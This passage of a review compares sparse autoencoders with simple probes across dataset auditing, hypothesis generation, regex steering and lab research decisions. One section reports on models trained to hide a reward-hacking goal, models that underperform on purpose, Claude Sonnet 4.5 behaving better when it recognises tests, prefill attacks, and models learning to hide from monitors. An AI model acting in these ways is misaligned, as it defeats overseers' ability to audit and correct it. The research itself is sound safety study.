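This check removes false suggestions but cannot find patterns the SAE missed. Latents vary with the random seed, and rare concepts often have no latent, so failing to find a pattern with one SAE is weak evidence that none exists. Discovery needs baselines as much as detection does. The baselines for discovery are a topic model, a language model that reads the data, and the texts on which an ordinary probe scores highest.

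### Flaws in datasets

While building the harmful-intent test, Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data by looking at what the latents with the largest mean differences responded to. One of the latents that best separated harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, included questions, but the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have learned that questions are safe.

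They were unsure whether they would ever have noticed this using only linear probes, short of reading the prompts by hand. Elsewhere in the same post, they say they could plausibly have found such flaws without an SAE, given more time. Either way, SAEs have a practical advantage here because the flaw is in the data, so the SAE need not belong to the model that the probe will run on. Someone can inspect a dataset with the public SAEs for Gemma 2 and then train the probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

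Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a public collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent, from the SAE with about 1 million latents, seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label turned out to be ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers, so some of the 25% may come from how the language models judge grammar.

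They also treated the majority vote as the correct answer and tested several classifiers trained on the original labels. The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression were all about as accurate as the original labels. On the mislabeled sentences, however, the single latent did best, and logistic regression did much worse than either SAE method.

This advantage has a cost. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the accuracy of any classifier is

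$$A = 0.25\,A_{wrong} + 0.75\,A_{right}$$

where $A_{wrong}$ is its accuracy on the mislabelled sentences and $A_{right}$ its accuracy on the others. The original labels have an $A$ of 0.75. Suppose two classifiers match that, and one gets 40% of the mislabelled sentences right while the other gets 20%. The first must then be right on 87% of the remaining sentences and the second on 93%. The latent is therefore useful for finding suspicious labels, but it is not a better judge of grammar overall.

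Logistic regression could also find the suspicious labels, without an SAE. When the team later checked the sentences that it classified as ungrammatical but that were labeled grammatical, most were ungrammatical.

In another case, reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe revealed the same pattern as a sparse autoencoder latent. The task was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, and a latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space. When the team ran a trained logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, the highest-scoring tokens were also mostly punctuation.

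In both cases the researchers already knew the answer when they tried the baseline, so the results show that a probe can reveal the flaw but don't show that someone using only a probe would have spotted it. A fairer test would give two groups the same flawed dataset, then give one group an SAE and the other a probe and a text collection.

Kantamneni and colleagues point to two advantages SAEs still have. Neuronpedia already has descriptions of many latents, and an SAE probe splits into separate latents that can each expose a different flaw, while a dense probe yields a single direction. The data that Smith and colleagues used had several flaws at once, including prompts that ended in brackets, and the highest-scoring texts of a dense probe might show only the most prominent flaw. The descriptions still need checking, since the best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989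 but was described as being about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Hypotheses about labelled text

Social scientists often have a large collection of texts with an outcome attached to each, such as headlines and their clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method called HypotheSAEs that proposes explanations for the outcome. The same five researchers wrote the position paper, so this is the inventors' own evidence for the argument above. The method works as follows:

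1. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, one vector of 1,536 numbers for the whole text. A TopK SAE with about a thousand latents learns to rebuild these embeddings. It can be that small because it only has to cover one collection.
2. A regression with an L1 penalty predicts the outcome from the latents. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly the desired number of latents, say 20, have nonzero weights.
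3. GPT-4o sees texts on which a selected latent is strongly or weakly active and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the description that best predicts the latent's activity becomes the hypothesis.

GPT-4o-mini then labels texts held back from training for each described concept, and a second regression tests which of the concepts predict the outcome.

The researchers prove a bound that links the latent to its description. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent fires on a text, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the described concept, and $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score measures how much the outcome differs with and without the concept:

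$$S(\hat{Z}) = \big|\,E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - E[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

The bound is

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description matches the latent. So a latent that predicts the outcome, together with an accurate description of it, gives a concept that predicts the outcome too.

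For example, if a latent fires on 10% of headlines, its concept occurs in 10%, and precision and recall are both 0.85, then $\delta$ is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17. If the latent's separation is 0.30, the concept's is at least 0.13. In the real headline data, though, nearly all the successful concepts had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, and this bound would guarantee nothing for a latent with a separation of that size. The test on held-out texts is therefore better evidence for a hypothesis than the theorem.

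Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on three collections: pairs of headlines that a website had shown to random visitors, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005 to 2007 US Congress labelled with the speaker's party. BERTopic groups text embeddings into topics, which a language model names. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model, asks it for hypotheses and revises them after mistakes. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The table gives the number that remained significant after a correction for 20 tests, and how well all 20 together predicted the outcome, measured by AUROC or, for the ratings, by the share of variance explained ($R^2$).

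| Method | Headlines: significant | Headlines: AUROC | Reviews: significant | Reviews: $R^2$ | Speeches: significant | Speeches: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

In total, 45 of the SAE's 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24 for the best competing method. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restate the rating. The SAE's hypotheses were more specific, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

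On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, and HypoGeniC took nearly 10 hours and cost $11.02, even though both used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to label every training text, while HypotheSAEs uses one only to describe and check the selected latents. BERTopic was faster and cheaper than all three, at 3 minutes and $0.19.

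HypotheSAEs had a smaller advantage where the right answers were known. The researchers took Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had sorted by subject, marked a few subjects as positive, and checked whether each method recovered them. HypotheSAEs beat BERTopic by an average of 0.06 in F1, but by only 0.02 on the bills.

Peng and colleagues report that selecting entries of the raw embedding instead of SAE latents gave worse hypotheses, but that baseline is weak, like the single entries of the residual stream in SAEBench. NLParam is a better control for how much of the gain comes from the SAE, because its units learn from the outcome and a language model describes them, much as one might interpret an ordinary probe. The SAE method's wins over NLParam are the best evidence that the unsupervised dictionary helps. Its win over HypoGeniC may be the least durable, because part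 of the case against prompting a language model is that it can take in only a few examples at a time. A current model that reads thousands of texts at once would be harder to beat.

The hypotheses also added to an older study of the same speeches, which had listed 300 short phrases that mark a speaker's party. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised it to 0.74. The phrase list links "oil companies" to Democrats without showing whether speakers praise or attack them. The corresponding SAE hypothesis is that the speech criticises oil companies.

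A significant hypothesis can still be uninteresting. The concept with the largest separation toward Republicans was the procedural formula "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled Congress in those years, so this probably reflects who was running the proceedings rather than what the party believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to account for background variables such as policy area or period. For example, if talk of tax cuts marked one party in one decade and the other party in the next, the two effects would cancel in the pooled data and the original method would miss the concept. The extension only has to change step 2, because the SAE's dictionary is already fixed by then.

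The same approach works on text that language models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* argues for it because having language models read such data is hard to scale, while an SAE offers many hypotheses without supervision. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found several differences between models, including that Grok-4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B also produced more tables and more corrupted characters than a Qwen3 model. The corrupted characters are the best example of discovery among these, because few people would have thought to test for them.

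### Regular expressions in generated code

SAEs did not lose on a problem that the company Benchify had in 2024, even though the concept was known in advance. Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to expose errors. It needed the tests to avoid regular expressions (regexes), which are compact patterns for matching text, such as anything that looks like a date. Benchify had tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both.

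Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *sieve coding*, used SAE latents to detect when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about to use a regex and to steer it away. This worked better than detecting and steering with directions from supervised probes, which they trained on examples they had collected themselves. They trained the SAEs for this problem on the residual stream at layers 8, 10 and 12, using 1 billion tokens of Python code and code-related instructions, and published them. The training took about 9 hours on an A100.

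Marks gave two reasons for the result. Examples that isolated the use of regexes were hard to collect, so the probes had poor training data. Steering with latents also had fewer side effects than changing the prompt. Benchify's instructions were so long that the model had trouble following them all, and using the prompt to fix the regex problem made it misbehave in other ways.

The concept itself probably mattered too. Smith and colleagues call the setting niche and note that SAEs can probably capture a concept as simple as a regex easily. An SAE trained on a billion tokens of code is likely to have a latent for it. Scarce labels can't fully explain the result, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gained nothing on average from scarcity across 113 datasets. Scarce labels help SAE probes only if the SAE's dictionary also contains a latent close to the concept.

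Marks guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAE, and he put the chance that the team was unlucky with its probe data at about 30%. He also expected larger models to follow the long instructions without steering. Another reader asked why one couldn't search the output for regexes and regenerate those lines. The reply was that a model commits to a regex earlier, for instance by not importing the modules that another solution would need, so one would have to regenerate whole blocks. Nobody in the discussion reported testing that. Benchify never put the system into production because it was concentrating on other parts of its product.

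The case suggests that whether a concept has a name, which is where Peng and colleagues draw the line, matters less than how hard it is to collect good labelled data for it. Marks had long argued that interpretability would be useful where something structural prevents people from collecting such data. Unknown concepts meet that condition because nobody can label a concept they have not thought of. The detector at Rakuten also meets it, because privacy rules kept real messages out of the training data. The regex problem fits less well, since Marks found its data annoying but not impossible to collect.

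### Auditing models with hidden goals

Auditors looking for a model's hidden goal have no labels to use, because they do not know what the goal is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such a goal, in an experiment described in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this. Other teams, who did not know the goal, then examined the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of its training data.

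Three of the four auditing teams found the goal. The fourth had no access to the training data, and success depended heavily on samples of that data. The result is therefore poor evidence for or against SAEs. All three successful teams could search the data, so their success doesn't show that they needed an SAE. Separating the effect of the SAE from the effect of the data would require some teams with only the data and others with only an SAE, and four teams are too few for that.

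Questioning a model may not be enough to uncover some hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access, which let auditors query a model and read its answers, was insufficient. Methods that read activations might help, but these include dense probes as well as SAEs, so the failure of questioning is not in itself a success for SAEs.

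*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on the same models, which have a range of planted behaviours. The models differ in how they were trained and how strongly they resist disclosure. If a model confesses when asked, every tool looks good, including a simple question. Varying the training is also useful because a tool may find a goal planted in one way and miss the same goal planted in another.

An SAE trained before a model was given a hidden goal may have no latent for that goal. Similarly, SAEs trained on ordinary text did worse on harmful chat requests than those fine-tuned on conversations. An auditor could still look for existing latents that have become unusually active, but this requires the model's weights and an SAE for that model. Questioning the model requires neither, so an SAE should have to find goals that questioning misses to justify the extra work.

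## Deciding whether to keep investing in SAEs

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. In the same update, the team reported that it could sometimes improve a steering vector by rebuilding it from SAE latents, but struggled to at other times. About a year later, it made SAE research a lower priority and published its reasons.

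### How Google DeepMind reached its decision

Smith and colleagues found their result on harmful intent disheartening, but write that it alone would not have changed their plans. Nobody knew yet which tasks suited SAEs, so one loss was weak evidence. They also considered negative results from three parallel projects, by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering.

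They then looked for cases where SAEs beat clear baselines and found few, mostly in niche settings such as the regex problem. They mention some promising signs, including in unlearning in image generators, auditing models and proposing hypotheses about labelled text. But they reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs win.

Several weak results can add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone thinks SAEs are equally likely to be a breakthrough that would win half of its benchmarks against simple baselines or a niche tool that would win one in ten. One loss lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 50% to 36%, and four independent losses lower it to 9%.

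The real tests were not independent, so they justify a smaller change than this. Most of them used Gemma Scope SAEs, and two of the three parallel papers shared authors with the Google DeepMind post. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote the probing paper, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper.

Smith and colleagues also weighed flaws in SAEs, including absorption, missing latents and low sensitivity (a latent fails to activate on many texts that fit its description). They thought the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs could transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested", and they deprioritised fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs.

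They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and did not claim that SAEs are useless or that nobody should work on them. They did not extend their result to every kind of shifted data, and they made no confident prediction about the flaws of future SAEs. They would consider returning to SAE research if they saw an important and tractable direction, or if others made progress on the core problems. They still wanted to see research that takes a known flaw in SAEs, works out its cause and checks that a change fixes it. They also suggested looking for SAEs that need much less compute but are of acceptable quality.

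The team moved to three other topics. Model diffing compares two versions of a model, for example before and after further training. Model organisms of deception are models that researchers train to deceive in order to study them. Thinking models write out long reasoning before they answer.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, partly because most existing techniques struggled with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team criticized its 2024 SAE work more harshly than before. It had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. The team now starts from a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a larger safety goal, and tries prompting,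 steering and probing before developing anything more complicated.

### Responses from other researchers

Kantamneni and colleagues could not rule out that SAEs were useful on other tasks, but concluded that the field needed to test interpretability methods against strong baselines. Writing less formally, the paper's two lead authors said that SAEs tended to look promising until the pair tried hard to find a better baseline. They thought further work on SAEs in their current form needed more successful applications to justify it. They still considered it reasonable to pursue an ambitious future version, since many scientific advances took years to produce results.

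Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher, objected that unsupervised learning is the only way to learn something new, and that the goal matters more than the details of the method. Nanda replied that people had hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply, and split activations completely into such concepts. He still thought the first was promising, and the team had tested the other two.

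Marks thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from some of its evidence. Poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. But he doesn't count a linear probe used only as a classifier as an interpretability method, because it explains nothing about the model. When such a probe beats an SAE, the result should therefore count against interpretability methods in general for that task. On this argument, a group that responds by switching from SAEs to another interpretability method for the same task has not learned enough from the loss.

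Conmy agreed with most of this and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly. He had moved toward evaluations and other uses of model internals. He still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort the field had put into them.

Marks and the Google DeepMind team also disagree about where interpretability could be valuable. Marks attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where no available data isolates the behaviour of interest. For example, a model may give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the person believes. Labelled answers cannot distinguish these possibilities if the person labelling them always agrees with the model.

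Marks thought a fair test of this use would let someone read the latents' descriptions and exclude the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT. One reader doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people spent as much effort on collecting data as on interpretability. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words worked well on SHIFT's biographies, which made that task weaker evidence for his approach.

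The broader change of December 2025 drew criticism from opposite directions. One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal view, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if researchers understand why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, or they will at least have some warning before it fails.

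Gao's main example of progress is his team's work on training new models with sparse circuits, rather than SAEs. In these models, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a simple behaviour. An earlier analysis of a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary model needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao would judge features by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from the features' descriptions and checking that the model still performs well. This is much stricter than auto-interpretation, and he says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind. His argument therefore supports the aim many people had for SAEs, but gives little reason to prefer today's SAEs as the way to reach it.

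A reply to Gao questioned whether the aim is attainable, since a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Another commenter defended the aim, arguing that there is a limit to how well simple monitors can work. If developers optimise a model against a monitor's signal, they reward the model for hiding what the monitor detects. This concern applies to both dense probes and SAE probes.

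*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the scoring. It argues that interpretability methods have overhead that the competing black-box methods lack, so the work that survives is whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a fair warning for someone who wants to know how a model works, but it doesn't help someone choosing a monitor, who has to deal with the overhead too. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by its record, for example the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism, which led to better designs for another kind of language model. None of the examples in that defense involves an SAE, so they bear more on Marks's broader question than on this decision.

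### What an SAE costs compared with a probe

Smith and colleagues note that even a few successes might not justify the cost of training and researching SAEs. Published figures use different units, but they clearly differ in scale.

| What someone trains | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, for the Gemma 2 models | More than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3 |
| Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models | About 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters |
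| One SAE on 300 million tokens, in Chanin's tests | About 3 hours on one high-end GPU |
| SAEs for the regex problem, on 1 billion tokens | About 9 hours on an A100 |
| Dense probe for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B | About 3,500 weights, fitted on 4,046 prompts |

The figures for the second release come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). At four bytes per number, one activation for each of the 4,046 prompts takes up less than 60 megabytes, and a laptop can fit a classifier to that much data in seconds. The comparison exaggerates the resources needed for a single SAE, because Gemma Scope 2 covers ten models and every layer of each. The two rows for smaller projects are a better guide for someone who needs an SAE at one layer of a small model.

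A trained SAE covers many concepts, whereas probing needs a new probe and new labels for each one. This favours SAEs when labels are expensive, but AxBench produced training data for less than a cent per concept, so the saving is small wherever a language model can write the examples. The saving matters more where nobody can write them, or where privacy rules prevent the use of real data, as at Rakuten.

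Most of the extra computation an SAE needs is for training, since running a trained SAE adds little to the computation of running the language model. The decision therefore depends partly on whether a trained SAE is already available. An academic who studies Gemma can download one for free. A company that wants to monitor its own new model has to train one, and may have to train another for the next model. A probe needs refitting too, but that takes far less computation.

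### What the laboratories did next

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, nine months after deprioritising SAE research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that this research remains a lower priority and presents the release as a tool for others to use. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. This helps researchers trace computations.

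The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use several earlier findings. They were trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption, and a penalty on latents that fire very often, which the team had tried by March 2025. The SAEs for chat models were fine-tuned from those for the base models. These changes are sensible, but better absorption scores do not show that the SAEs now beat a dense probe. For steering and studying particular behaviours, Google DeepMind recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for most users, and the highest range it lists is 90 to 150. Kantamneni and colleagues got their best probes from SAEs with a much higher L0, so anyone building a detector on Gemma Scope 2 should first test SAEs with an L0 near 150.

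Google DeepMind lists three areas of safety research that used the first Gemma Scope: hallucination, finding secrets that a model keeps, and training safer models. The hallucination work is a good example of discovery. Researchers used an SAE to find features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and steering with those features changed whether the model said that it didn't know. They hadn't used refusals to choose the features, so the link is less likely to be a result of how they selected them.

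The evidence on extracting secrets from models is less favourable to SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best method was a prefill attack, in which someone writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. This requires neither an SAE nor access to activations.

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested SAEs on a practical problem. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simpler method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its team, back when it worked on SAEs, would have expected them to make such an abstract concept easier to steer.

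This loss is informative because nobody designed the task as a benchmark for SAEs. However, it involves only one concept, which the researchers could name. The vector may also have contained something related to misalignment and so caused part of the behaviour behind the 8% figure. Google DeepMind's team considers this possible in principle but does not think it happened. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the case to argue for testing methods on concrete safety tasks.

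Lindsey's team kept using features, combining them with probes, steering and prefills to explore Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in its audits. It treats an objective task mainly as a final check on an explanation, while Google DeepMind's team often uses one to guide the research from the start. Under the approach Lindsey's team takes, an SAE can be worth having if it suggests an idea that another method then confirms, even if it would lose to a simple baseline as a detector.

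For monitors that run all the time, practice differs: Google's probes for cyberattack requests use no SAE, while Rakuten's detector for personal data does.

Research on SAEs has also continued in 2026, with more attention to what they are for, as in Peng and colleagues' ICML position paper, and to how to check them, as in Korznikov and colleagues' random controls.
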